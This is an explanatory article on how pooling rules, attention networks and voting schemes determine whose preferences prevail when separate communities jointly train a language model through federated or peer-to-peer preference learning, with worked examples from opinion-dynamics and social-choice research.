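# Whose values prevail when preference learning is spread across networked communities

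## How separate communities come to train one model

Preference learning trains a model on people's judgements of which of two or more responses is better. Developers of language models use it after the initial training on text, because people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write down rules for one. The usual procedure is to gather all the judgements in one place and fit one model to them. Newer research leaves the judgements with the groups that made them, such as hospitals, countries or the users of one service, and links the groups through training. Here, a community is a group that pools its members' preferences and enters training as one participant. Communities with different values want different answers to the same prompt, so the method of linking them also determines whose preferences the model follows, often without anyone having chosen that rule.

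### From comparisons to a trained model

A record in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two responses and a mark against the one an annotator preferred. To make such records usable, researchers suppose that each response y has a reward r(y), a number saying how good it is by the annotators' lights, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their rewards. The standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

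P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 between rewards gives 0.73, and a gap of 6 gives 0.998. Adding ten to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps.

A reward model is a network trained to assign each response a reward, r. The loss for each comparison is log(1 + e^(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected)))), which is small when the preferred response has a much higher reward and large when the rejected response has the higher one. Training reduces the total loss over all the comparisons.

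The formula does not record who made each judgement. If 73 annotators in a hundred firmly choose one response and 27 firmly choose the other, the fitted rewards differ by about 1. They differ by the same amount if all hundred waver and pick the first response 73% of the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the method treats disagreement as noise around a shared truth, and that fitting becomes a form of voting when people really disagree. With unlimited comparisons and freedom to assign any reward to any response, the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda score, the probability of beating a randomly drawn alternative. This rule favours responses that nearly everyone can accept over those that divide people. A community's reward is therefore already a compromise among its members before any other community is involved.

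The last stage adjusts the language model towards high-reward responses while penalising it for moving away from a reference, usually the model as it stood beforehand. Training looks for the distribution p over responses that maximises

average reward under p − β × KL(p ‖ reference)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p departs from the reference, and β is the temperature. The best p has a closed form: it multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r(y)/β) and rescales so that the total is one. Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference, with rewards one unit apart. At β = 4 the better one ends with 56% of the probability, at β = 1 with 73%, and at β = ¼ with 98%. A low temperature thus turns a modest preference into near certainty. (Halpern and colleagues write β for the reciprocal, so a large β in their formulas means harder optimisation.)

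### Why the judgements stay local

Part of the reason communities do not pool their preference data is legal. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, 2026) cites the American health-privacy law HIPAA, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and claims of data sovereignty, and gives the example of a medical professional in one hospital who rates two treatment recommendations. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds that most people do not want to hand over their prompts and choices. These records often reveal what *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) describes as "personal, cultural, and political nuances".

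Federated learning is the best-developed way for separate communities to train one model. Participants, called clients, keep their raw data and send only updates or scores to a coordinating server. Google and Apple were already using it in phone keyboards, with potentially millions of clients, when Wang, Charles and colleagues wrote *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021). Communities are closer to what the paper calls the cross-silo setting, in which two to a few hundred organisations take part and most are present in every round.

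Keeping data local does not by itself keep it private. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *PluralLLM*, warn that an adversary may infer sensitive information from the parameters that clients share. Much of the preference research also simulates separate communities. *PluralLLM*, for example, uses opinion surveys from the Pew Research Center and treats each group of respondents as a client. The need to keep data local is easier to document than the use of this approach by communities that refused to pool their data.

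### One round of training

In the most common arrangement a server sits in the middle. A round of federated averaging, the standard algorithm, runs as follows in Wang and colleagues' account. The server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains its copy for several steps on its own data and returns the change in the parameters. The server takes a weighted average of the changes, adds it to the shared model and begins again. If client i returns the change Δᵢ and has weight pᵢ, with the weights summing to one, then

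new model = old model + Σ pᵢΔᵢ

Clients can also return selector models or scores. In Wu and colleagues' method, each client trains a "binary selector", a model that only picks the better of two responses. The server averages the selectors over many rounds, uses the result to label pairs of responses written by its own language model, and trains the language model on those labels. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) requires no training by the communities. The server's model writes responses, and each country or demographic group scores them locally with a ready-made preference predictor. The server then combines the scores into one number per response, using a formula called the pooling rule, and updates the model. In all these versions, whoever runs the server controls the weights.

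Participants can also train a model without a server. In Jiang's peer-to-peer version, each participant trains its own copy of the model directly on its own comparisons, without a separate reward model. It then replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Power of Multiple Gossip Steps*, analyse the same cycle with the averaging repeated several times between training steps, which draws the copies closer together. Someone must choose how much weight each participant gives its neighbours' models. *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026) varies this weight for six nodes in a ring, using medical images. At a mixing coefficient of 0, a node ignores its neighbours, and at 1 it replaces its own model with the average of its two neighbours' models. At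 two thirds, all three models count equally.

Communities may instead keep separate models with no plan to merge them, a case Vojnović (2026) studies in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*. In each round, a community observes its neighbours' current models, trains its own model to the optimum against its own preferences, and publishes the result for others to observe. Unlike in peer averaging, the neighbours' models enter the training objective itself. The objective penalises a community's model for moving away from a reference, which can be an average of the models the community observes. The rival responses against which the community judges its own model's responses can also come from such an average. Communities do not share their preference data. Vojnović assumes that a community sees the exact probabilities in its neighbours' models, though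 in practice it might see only a sample of their responses.

### Attention among three communities

A directed graph shows which communities observe which others. Each community is a point, and in Vojnović's convention an arrow runs from the observed community to its observer, the direction in which information travels. Each observer takes a weighted average of the communities' current positions, including its own. The weights it uses, called attention weights, sum to one. The attention matrix is the table of all these weights, with one row for each observer.

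One of Vojnović's examples has a central community and two outer ones. The centre gives 0.4 of its attention to itself and 0.3 to each outer community. Each outer community gives 0.8 to itself and 0.2 to the centre, and the outer two do not observe each other.

| Attention given by | to the centre | to outer 1 | to outer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Outer 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
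| Outer 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Suppose the centre starts at position 1 on some scale and the two outer communities start at 0. One round of averaging, without any preference training, moves the centre to 0.4 and the outer communities to 0.2, so the centre moves three times as far.

Every row sums to one, but the columns do not. The centre receives 0.8 in total and each outer community 1.1, so the centre gets the least attention despite its position in the drawing. Over many rounds of averaging, the shares of attention, which Vojnović calls influence, settle at ¼ for the centre and ⅜ for each outer community. The theory of peer-to-peer training mostly excludes such cases. Jiang and Li and colleagues both assume that any two participants give each other the same weight, which makes the columns sum to one as well and gives everyone the same influence. Vojnović argues that real deployments are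 often asymmetric, for instance when participants weigh one another by confidence or rank, or when smaller models learn from the outputs of a larger one that does not learn from them.

### What it means to prevail

A community's values can prevail in three senses. Its preferences may have a larger effective weight than others', meaning a larger coefficient in the final outcome. Where preferences conflict, the model may give the response that this community wants and others oppose. Or the model may have a higher alignment score for this community, meaning that its answers match the community's own more closely. In APPA, for example, Srewa and colleagues score this match from 0 to 1 by comparing the model's distribution over the answers to a survey question with the group's predicted distribution.

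A hypothetical example with the three communities shows how these differ. In this example, the effective weights equal the influences, each community scores two responses, X and Y, from 0 to 1, and the model gives the response with the higher weighted sum of scores.

| | Effective weight | Score for X | Score for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | ¼ | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Each outer community | ⅜ | 0.8 | 0.9 |

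X totals 0.75 and Y totals 0.70, so the model gives X. The centre gets the response it prefers despite having the smallest weight, because it cares five times as much about the difference. Even so, X suits the centre less well than it suits the communities that prefer Y, 0.6 against 0.8. With the same weights, a rule that counted only which response each community prefers would choose Y, by three quarters of the weight to one quarter. Adding the rewards is also valid only if 0.6 means the same in every community. Comparisons made inside one community cannot establish that, because they fix only the gaps between its own rewards.

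Equal weights can likewise leave communities with very unequal alignment scores. In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) simulated forty users in four groups of ten, gave each user the same amount of data, and trained one reward model by federated averaging. Each group preferred either elementary or PhD-level answers, and either humorous or serious ones. The shared model ranked 50.4% of held-out pairs correctly across all users, no better than chance, but its accuracy ranged from about 20% for the group that wanted elementary, serious answers to about 80% for the group that wanted PhD-level, humorous ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the poor average to conflicting preferences cancelling out. The rewards of paired responses were also close together, which suggests that a slight lean in the shared model was enough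 to decide most pairs one way. The users were artificial and their tastes perfectly opposed, so the spread may be different in real communities.

### Two baselines

Whether a community is over-represented depends on what counts as its fair share, and two definitions are common. The first gives every community the same weight. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (2025) includes this as plain averaging, which divides the sum of the groups' rewards by the number of groups. The second gives every person the same weight, so a community counts in proportion to its membership. Suppose the central community has 200 members and each of the two outer communities has 400. The central community's influence of ¼ is then less than its fair share under the first definition, which is ⅓, but more than its fair share under the second, which is ⅕.

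When each community gets equal weight, its members' influence depends on how the boundaries are drawn. If an outer community splits into two like-minded halves, its members double their combined weight relative to the centre's. Overlapping groups make this problem worse. The American groups in APPA include men, white people, Southerners and Republicans, so a white Republican man from the South belongs to all four.

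Equal weight per person avoids that, but a large community can outvote a small one on every question that divides them, even if the small one cares much more. It also requires counting people, and training systems usually count records. Wang and colleagues show that federated averaging has the same objective as training on the pooled data when each client's weight is proportional to the size of its dataset. PluralLLM weights its groups this way. A community whose members each supply a thousand comparisons then counts ten times as much as an equally large one whose members each supply a hundred.

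Communities can also choose a weighting without meaning to when they choose a training setup. Jiang's server typically weights clients by dataset size, while his peer-to-peer objective weights every participant equally, so the same communities with the same comparisons would train towards different goals depending on whether they used a server.

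## How repeated averaging turns attention into influence

The influences of ¼ and ⅜ in the three-community example come from a standard model of opinion change, which repeats that example's round of averaging with the same attention weights every time. John French set out the idea in 1956 in work on social power, and the statistician Morris DeGroot gave it its best-known form in 1974, so the model often carries both names. If x(t) is the list of positions after t rounds and A is the attention matrix, then

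x(t+1) = A x(t)

and the positions after t rounds are Aᵗx(0). A position can be one number, such as an estimate of a temperature. It can also be a list of numbers or a probability distribution, as Golub (2026), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, points out. The model therefore covers people who exchange estimates as well as computers that average the parameters of their models.

### Where the positions settle

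Positions converge to a consensus from any starting point if the network is strongly connected and aperiodic. In a strongly connected network, a chain of attention leads from each participant to every other. Aperiodicity prevents endless cycling, such as when two participants ignore their own positions and copy each other's, swapping positions every round. A strongly connected network is aperiodic if at least one participant gives some attention to their own position. When both conditions hold, participants at the low end of the range hear, directly or through others, from someone higher up, and those at the high end hear from someone lower down, so the range keeps shrinking.

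The point of agreement follows from a quantity that averaging leaves unchanged. Suppose that a set of weights s, one for each participant and adding up to one, satisfies sA = s. For participant j this means

sⱼ = Σᵢ sᵢAᵢⱼ

The average of the positions under these weights is the same in every round, because s x(t+1) = sA x(t) = s x(t). Once everyone holds the same position, that position must equal this average. The consensus is therefore Σ sⱼxⱼ(0), and sⱼ is participant j's influence. A participant's influence is thus the attention it receives, weighted by each observer's own influence. Golub and Jackson (2010) note in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that Google's PageRank scores web pages on a closely related principle.

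In the three-community example, let c be the centre's influence and o the influence of each outer community. The columns of the attention matrix then give

c = 0.4c + 0.2o + 0.2o

o = 0.3c + 0.8o

The second equation gives 0.2o = 0.3c, so o is 1.5 times c. Since c + 2o = 1, c is ¼ and o is ⅜. If the centre starts at 1 and the outer communities at 0, the positions should settle at ¼, and they approach it quickly:

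| Round | Centre | Each outer community | Influence-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.256 | 0.248 | 0.25 |

### A hub and its spokes

The same calculation works for a hub with any number of spokes that don't observe one another. Suppose each spoke gives the hub a share a of its attention and keeps the rest, while the hub gives the spokes b in total and keeps the rest. If the hub's influence is h, the spokes together have 1 − h, and

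h = (1 − b)h + a(1 − h)

so bh = a(1 − h), and

h = a / (a + b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.6 this gives ¼, as before. The formula does not depend on the number of spokes, so with a hundred spokes instead of two, the hub still has an influence of ¼. The spokes split the other ¾ equally, which gives each an influence of 0.0075. The hub, which was the least influential participant in the small network, now has 33 times the influence of any other.

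The hub's influence depends only on the ratio of a to b. Golub and Jackson, who use this network as an example, point out that the hub can keep a large influence even when the spokes almost ignore it. If each spoke gives the hub 1% of its attention and the hub gives the spokes 1% in total, the hub's influence is ½. A participant gains influence by changing its view slowly as well as by attracting attention. If b = 0, the hub never changes its view, and its influence is 1.

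The number of people who observe a participant directly can also be a poor guide to that participant's influence. In another of Golub and Jackson's examples, people stand in a line. Each gives most of their attention to the person in front and the rest to the person behind. The first person has nobody in front, so they give the larger share to themselves. If that share is 80%, the first person has about three quarters of all the influence in a long line, although only the second person observes them directly. They influence everyone else through the people in between.

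### When influence is equal, and when it follows links

All participants have the same influence exactly when the columns of the attention matrix sum to one as well as the rows. Each participant then receives as much attention as it gives, and equal weights satisfy sA = s. Most peer-to-peer theory uses symmetric attention, which is sufficient for this but not necessary. In a ring where each participant gives half its attention to itself and half to the next participant, attention between neighbours goes only one way, but every column still sums to one.

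When all links are mutual and each participant divides its attention equally among its neighbours, influence is proportional to the number of links. If participant i has dᵢ links and the total over all participants is D, its influence is dᵢ/D. Dividing this among dᵢ neighbours sends 1/D along each link. Each neighbour sends 1/D back, so each participant's influence stays the same. Bullo, Fagnani and Franci (2019), in *Finite-Time Influence Systems and the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, also state the result for links of unequal strength. Influence is then proportional to the total strength of a participant's links, provided that each link is equally strong in both directions before the participants scale their weights to sum to one.

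Counting each community's link to itself, the centre has three links and each outer community has two. If each community divides its attention equally among itself and those it observes, this rule gives the centre 3/7 of the influence, or 43%, compared with 25% under the original weights. The links are the same in both cases, so knowing who observes whom is not enough to work out whose position prevails.

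### Finding a truth by averaging

Economists studied these formulas mainly to learn whether groups find the truth. In Golub and Jackson's version, each person starts with an independent estimate equal to the true value plus a random error that is zero on average. A plain average of many such estimates is close to the truth, but the consensus weights each estimate by that person's influence. If each estimate has variance σ², the consensus has variance σ²Σsⱼ². A hub with an influence of ¼ contributes σ²/16 to that variance, however many spokes surround it. Golub and Jackson call a growing group wise if it converges on the truth, and they prove that this happens if and only if the largest single influence shrinks to zero.

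Golub and Jackson also ask which networks have this property. With mutual links and equal weights, wisdom fails only if one person keeps a substantial share of all the links as the group grows. In other networks, a small group prevents wisdom if everyone else pays it enough attention, directly or through intermediaries. Golub and Jackson give two conditions that together guarantee wisdom. Small groups must not get vastly more attention than they give out, which excludes the hub, and they must give some attention to the bulk of society, which excludes the line. According to Golub, nobody has yet found conditions that are both exact and easy to interpret.

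These results describe what happens if averaging never stops, but groups usually stop earlier. Bullo and colleagues show that a crowd can be wise after any fixed number of rounds and unwise in the limit, or the reverse. The hub formula illustrates the first case. If a and b shrink together as the group grows, a few rounds barely spread the hub's position, so its error hardly affects the group's average. With enough rounds, the hub's influence still reaches ½.

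Repeated averaging also counts the same information more than once. In the first round, a neighbour's estimate is new information, so it is reasonable to average it with one's own. By the second round, the neighbour's estimate includes things one has already heard. In the three-community network, for example, each outer community's starting position makes up 30% of the centre's position after one round, so each outer community then hears its own starting position repeated back as part of the centre's. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call the failure to allow for such repetition persuasion bias. Because of this bias, a person's influence depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are. A fully rational participant would use knowledge of the network to discount information they had already counted.

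### How long consensus takes

Influence determines where the positions meet, and other properties of the attention matrix determine how soon. In the table above, the gap between the centre and the average of the outer communities shrinks to a fifth of its size each round. Disagreement between the two outer communities lasts much longer because they don't observe each other, and the centre passes on a mixture in which their differences cancel. If they start at 1 and −1, with the centre at 0, the centre stays at 0 and the outer two move to 0.8 and −0.8, then to 0.64 and −0.64.

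The factors 0.2 and 0.8 are eigenvalues of the attention matrix, numbers by which a particular pattern of disagreement shrinks in one round. The largest of them in size, leaving aside the eigenvalue of 1 that belongs to agreement itself, sets the pace. Researchers write it λ₂, and the time that disagreement takes to halve is roughly

ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

which is 3.1 rounds here. Because the slowest pattern outlasts the others, it also shapes the disagreement that remains. After a few rounds the three communities stand in the same arrangement on any issue that divided the outer two, with one outer community at each end and the centre between them. DeMarzo and colleagues derive a general version of this, in which opinions on many separate issues line up along a single left–right spectrum.

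Homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself, slows agreement. If the members of two equally large blocs give a share q of their attention to their own bloc and the rest to the other, each round of averaging multiplies the gap between the blocs' average positions by 2q − 1.

| Attention kept inside the bloc | Gap multiplied each round by | Rounds for the gap to halve | Gap left after ten rounds |
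|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.4 | practically none |
| 90% | 0.8 | 3.1 | 11% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 34 | 82% |

In *How Homophily Affects Diffusion and Learning in Networks* (2008), a forerunner of their 2012 article on the subject, Golub and Jackson prove that homophily sets a lower limit on λ₂, and therefore on the time to consensus. In large networks made up of separate "islands", homophily closely predicts how quickly consensus forms.

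In all three rows of the table, each bloc has half the influence, so homophily delays the consensus here but doesn't change it. In Golub and Jackson's examples, how quickly a group agrees is likewise independent of how accurate it is. If everyone copies one person, the group agrees at once and may be wrong, while people who mostly keep to their own views and spread the rest of their attention evenly get close to the truth very slowly. The delay does matter when training stops after a fixed number of rounds. At 99%, most of the original disagreement between two communities remains after ten rounds of averaging, and their influences are a poor guide to either one's position.

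### When there is no truth to find

Golub and Jackson note that the positions could also be behaviours that people adjust to fit in with their neighbours. The conditions for consensus and the calculation of influence are the same for preferences as for estimates, but unequal influence has a different effect. When everyone is estimating the same quantity, all the starting positions are right on average, so a change in influence alters the likely size of the error but not the expected answer. Communities with different values start from different positions, so a change in influence moves the expected outcome towards some of them and away from others. If the hub with a hundred spokes starts at 1 and all the spokes start at 0, the consensus is 0.25, whereas weighting all participants equally would give about 0.01.

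A wise network gives little protection against this. In a large population split into two equal blocs, each member of the first might have nine times the influence of each member of the second. As the population grows, every individual's influence shrinks towards zero, so the network passes Golub and Jackson's test, but the first bloc still has 90% of the influence. This hardly matters when people are estimating a fact, because the errors within each bloc cancel out. But when they are averaging preferences, the outcome lies nine tenths of the way from what the second bloc wants to what the first bloc wants.

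When a question has a correct answer, accuracy can also justify unequal weights, because a group does well to listen more to its better-informed members. Preferences have no correct answer, so the justification for any set of weights has to come from a view of fairness, such as equal weight per community or per person.

Coordination games offer some evidence on how people behave in this situation. Discover's *Motivated minorities win* quotes a study in which participants in a network tried to agree on one colour, although a well-connected minority preferred a different colour from the majority. They reached agreement in 24 of 27 games, and the minority's colour won all 24. But in *Humans strategically avoid connecting to others who agree*, a 2023 experiment, the majority's colour won in 83.9% of the networks that converged. The evidence for the majority's advantage was clear where links changed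 during the game and only marginal where they stayed fixed. Participants in these games choose between two colours and do not average, so the results are better evidence about the importance of connections than about the averaging formula.

### Tests on people

Laboratory tests of the formula use estimates because experimenters can then control what each participant knows at the start. In *Influential listeners*, Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012) put people in groups of four for twelve rounds of communication. Assuming that participants paid equal attention to everyone they listened to, the formula predicted influences of 42%, 10%, 16% and 32% for the four people in the unbalanced network. The influences that the researchers estimated from the participants' answers were much closer together, at 27%, 20%, 22% and 31%. They concluded that people gain influence by listening to many others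 as well as by having many listeners.

Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, ran a similar experiment with 144 students in Barcelona. In groups of four, each student received a private estimate of an unknown number. Over sixteen rounds, the students entered guesses, saw the guesses of those they listened to, and earned more the closer their guesses were to the number. They could see a diagram of the network throughout. After learning of the earlier result, Brandts and colleagues repeated the procedure on Corazzini and colleagues' network with 76 students in Valencia.

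| Share of influence (%) | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 | Participant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corazzini and colleagues' network: formula | 42 | 10 | 16 | 32 |
| Their estimates | 27 | 20 | 22 | 31 |
| Brandts and colleagues' repeat | 46 | 3 | 21 | 29 |
| Brandts and colleagues' own network: formula | 38 | 7 | 19 | 36 |
| Their estimates | 36 | 7 | 22 | 34 |

The formula fits both of Brandts and colleagues' unbalanced networks well. In Corazzini and colleagues' network, it even distinguishes among participants 2, 3 and 4, who each have one listener besides themselves. Participant 4's listener is participant 1, whom everyone hears. The guesses moved closer together, but no group ended a sixteen-round block in full consensus, with all four guesses identical.

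It is still unclear why the two teams disagree. Brandts and colleagues suggest that their task was harder and rewarded careful thought less, which may have led people to fall back on simple averaging. In *Boundedly Rational Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, Battiston and Stanca (2015) varied how many people a participant listened to while holding constant how many listened to that participant. Listening to more people increased a participant's influence, although participants took the network's structure into account only to a limited extent.

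This finding challenges an assumption about the attention weights more than it challenges the formula. Under Corazzini and colleagues' alternative rule, a person weights each neighbour in proportion to dᵖ, where d is the number of others the neighbour listens to and p is a constant. At p = 0 all neighbours count equally, and at p = 1 someone who listens to three others counts three times as much as someone who listens to one. The weights still stay constant from round to round, so influence still comes from solving sA = s, with a different matrix A. For people, the main difficulty is determining that matrix.

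Larger experiments have tested whether central participants make a group less accurate. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in food, and those in networks could revise their answers twice. Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* reports that group estimates became more accurate in decentralised networks and less accurate in centralised ones. Averaging with equal influence cannot produce this improvement, because it leaves the group's mean unchanged. For the mean to improve, the more accurate participants must have more influence than the others, as they would if they revised their first answers less.

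Groups sometimes make more accurate estimates when influence is centralised. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in 99 groups. Decentralised influence gave smaller errors when the first estimates were roughly normally distributed, but centralised influence did better when a few people made extremely high guesses. An extreme guess shifts a plain average a long way, while a randomly chosen central person is unlikely to have made it. This argument treats extreme positions as mistakes, which a group with unusual preferences would have good reason to dispute.

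### Language models in conversation

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (January 2026), Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues replaced the people with language models. They connected twenty agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and had them exchange written opinions for 80 rounds on topics including bitcoin, veganism, euthanasia and remote work. A prompt told each agent whether to start for, against or neutral. It also told "self-confident" agents to give their own previous opinion 80% of the weight and "open-minded" agents to give theirs 60%, with the rest divided equally among their neighbours. Another model scored every message, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

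The agents usually came close to agreement. Across 315 runs, the standard deviation of their final scores averaged 0.083, compared with a starting value of around 0.4 in the bitcoin discussions. In 108 runs without numerical weights in the prompts, the final figure was higher, at 0.165. Disagreement halved in about the time the theory predicts from λ₂, across networks with a wide range of λ₂.

The influence-weighted average of the starting opinions did not predict where the consensus settled. It missed the final opinions by a root-mean-square error of 0.32 on the 0-to-1 scale. Sorted into for, neutral and against, the forecasts were right 32% of the time, no better than chance. Both figures are weaker evidence than they look, because when twenty agents draw their stances at random, the weighted average of their starting opinions usually falls near the middle of the scale. The comparison therefore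 mostly shows that the agents did not stay near the middle.

Another 150 runs, which began with a large majority on one side, are more informative. Groups that started against bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that started in favour could end up against. On veganism, groups leaned in favour instead. Yazici and colleagues attribute these leanings to biases from the model's training. They saw similar biases in other models, though the main results come from one model that is now old.

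A small addition to the averaging model would produce both the correct speed and the wrong destination. Suppose that in each round the agents also move a small fraction ε of the way towards m, the model's own leaning on the topic:

x(t+1) = (1 − ε)A x(t) + εm

Each round then multiplies disagreement by (1 − ε)λ₂, which is almost λ₂ when ε is small. But the starting positions lose a fraction ε of their remaining weight every round. With ε at 5%, they retain less than 2% of the weight after 80 rounds, and m has the rest. In the long run the agents agree on m whatever the attention matrix is, so influence determines the outcome only when nothing else keeps shifting the agents' positions.

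The experiment is a hard case for the formula, because all the agents shared one model's leanings and held their starting opinions only because a prompt told them to. When software averages numbers with known weights, the formula describes the averaging exactly. In preference training, communities also go back to their own judgements between rounds, which pulls each community differently. The attention matrix can therefore still affect whose preferences the result follows, but a single average of the starting positions no longer gives that result.

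## Voting when preferences depend on neighbours

A group can make a decision without consensus by voting, but links between people still affect the result. Voters may care how their neighbours fare, hand their votes to people they trust, or change their minds before the count.

### Counting ranked votes

In a ranked vote, each voter lists the options from best to worst. A scoring rule awards a fixed number of points for each place on the list, and the option with the most points wins. Plurality gives one point for first place and nothing for the rest. With m options, the Borda count gives m − 1 points for first place, m − 2 for second, and so on down to zero. An option's Borda total is the number of votes it would collect across separate head-to-head contests with every rival. A Condorcet winner is an option that wins a majority in each of those contests.

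These rules can disagree. Suppose three voters rank the options a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. Option a is the Condorcet winner, by three votes to two against either rival. The Borda count gives a six points and b seven, because no voter puts b last. Some elections have no Condorcet winner, since majorities can prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. (Maximal lotteries deal with such cycles by choosing at random, with suitable probabilities.)

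A scoring rule can weight voters unequally by multiplying the points on each ballot by the voter's weight. Several of the models below calculate these weights from a network.

### Caring about neighbours' satisfaction

*Empathetic Social Choice on Social Networks* (Salehi-Abari and Boutilier, 2014) derives voters' weights from how much people care about one another. Each person has an intrinsic utility for every option, which measures how much they like it for themselves. Each person also divides their concern between themselves and their neighbours in shares that sum to one. The table of these shares, W, has the same form as an attention matrix. The group chooses the option with the highest total utility.

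In the local model, people care about their neighbours' intrinsic utilities. Person j's utility for option a is

uⱼ(a) = Σₖ wⱼₖ × (intrinsic utility of k for a)

Summing this over all voters multiplies k's intrinsic utility by Σⱼ wⱼₖ, the sum of column k. A voter's weight is the total concern they receive, including their own. If each of the three communities divides its concern in the same proportions as its attention, the column sums are 0.8 for the centre and 1.1 for each outer community. Dividing these by three gives the centre a share of 27% and each outer community 37%.

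In the global model, people care about how satisfied their neighbours are overall, which depends in turn on their neighbours' neighbours:

uⱼ(a) = wⱼⱼ × (intrinsic utility of j for a) + Σₖ≠ⱼ wⱼₖuₖ(a)

These equations have a single solution if everyone gives themselves at least some weight. To find the voters' weights, let vⱼ be the amount by which total utility rises when something makes j happier by one unit. That includes j's own unit and the effect on everyone who cares about j:

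vⱼ = 1 + Σₖ≠ⱼ vₖwₖⱼ

Person j's intrinsic utility enters only through the share wⱼⱼ, so j's weight is wⱼⱼvⱼ. For the centre and an outer community this gives

v(centre) = 1 + 0.4 v(outer)

v(outer) = 1 + 0.3 v(centre)

The solutions are 1.591 and 1.477. Multiplying them by the self-weights of 0.4 and 0.8 gives 0.636 and 1.182, or shares of 21% and 39%. The same matrix now has three different sets of weights:

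| Process | Centre | Each outer community |
|---|---|---|
| Local empathy | 26.7% | 36.7% |
| Repeated averaging | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Global empathy | 21.2% | 39.4% |

These differences can change the winner. Suppose the centre scores X at 0.6 and Y at 0.1, while each outer community scores X at 0.8 and Y at 0.95. X then wins if the centre's share is above 23%, so it wins under local empathy and repeated averaging but loses under global empathy.

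The processes differ much more for the slow-changing hub, where hub and spokes give each other only 1% of their attention. With a hundred spokes, both empathetic models give the hub about 2% of the weight, compared with half under repeated averaging. Repeated averaging lets the spokes' starting positions fade, but the global model always applies each person's self-weight to their original preference. Salehi-Abari and Boutilier show that people could reach the global model's solution by repeatedly observing their neighbours' utilities and updating their own. They note that this process is a special case of the Friedkin–Johnsen model of opinion change, in which people keep returning to their initial views.

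Salehi-Abari, Boutilier and Larson (2019), in *Empathetic Decision Making in Social Networks*, give an example with four voters in which each model elects a different option. Two voters rank a first, one ranks b first and one ranks c first. Multiplying the Borda points by the weights gives these totals:

| Model | Voters' weights | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic preferences only | 1, 1, 1, 1 | **5** | 4 | 3 |
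| Local empathy | 0.70, 0.40, 1.50, 1.40 | 3.7 | **5.1** | 3.2 |
| Global empathy | 0.71, 0.27, 0.65, 2.36 | 2.6 | 4.4 | **5.0** |

The paper gives 3.3 for a in the local model, but its weights give 3.7. Option b wins with either figure. The others care most about the third voter, who does well in the local model. That voter keeps only 20% of their concern for themselves and gives 60% to the fourth, who wants c, so in the global model most of the benefit passes to the fourth.

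Simulations suggest that such reversals could be common. Salehi-Abari and colleagues generated networks of about a thousand people, each giving themselves a weight of 0.25, and assigned everyone a random ranking of five options. With Borda scoring, a count that ignored global empathy picked the wrong winner in 51% of 2,500 runs, with an average loss of 22% of the gap between the best and worst options. A count that ignored local empathy picked the wrong winner in 58%, with an average loss of 28% of that gap. Treating global empathy as local lowered the error rate to 12%, except in strongly hierarchical networks, where the two models diverged.

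These figures are high because random rankings leave all the options nearly tied, so small changes in weight can tip the result. The researchers also used 3,800 complete ballots from the Dublin West constituency in Ireland's 2002 general election. Ignoring global empathy still changed the Borda winner in 39% of runs and the plurality winner in 23%, but the average loss under plurality was less than 2% of the gap. The network and the empathy were simulated, and the simulation placed voters in the network without regard to their preferences. These experiments don't measure how much real voters care about their neighbours' satisfaction.

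Such weights also face a moral objection. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that counting people's preferences about what others should get is a form of double counting. If many people who never swim want a new pool for the swimmers' sake, the swimmers' wishes count more than once. In the same way, these weights shift influence from communities that nobody else cares about to those that others care about.

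### Handing votes to someone else

Salehi-Abari and Boutilier compare local empathy to delegating part of one's vote to each neighbour. In liquid democracy, each person either votes or delegates their whole vote to someone else, who can pass it on again. The weight of each person who votes is the number of people whose delegation chains end with them, including themselves. In an attention matrix, someone who delegates gives all their attention to one other person, and someone who votes gives it all to themselves.

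Voting weight can build up quickly because delegates can pass on all the votes they have received. If forty people delegate to Anna and thirty to Ben, and Anna then delegates to Ben, Ben casts 72 votes, including Anna's and his own. When Germany's Pirate Party used an online system of this kind in the early 2010s, a few members collected a large number of delegations.

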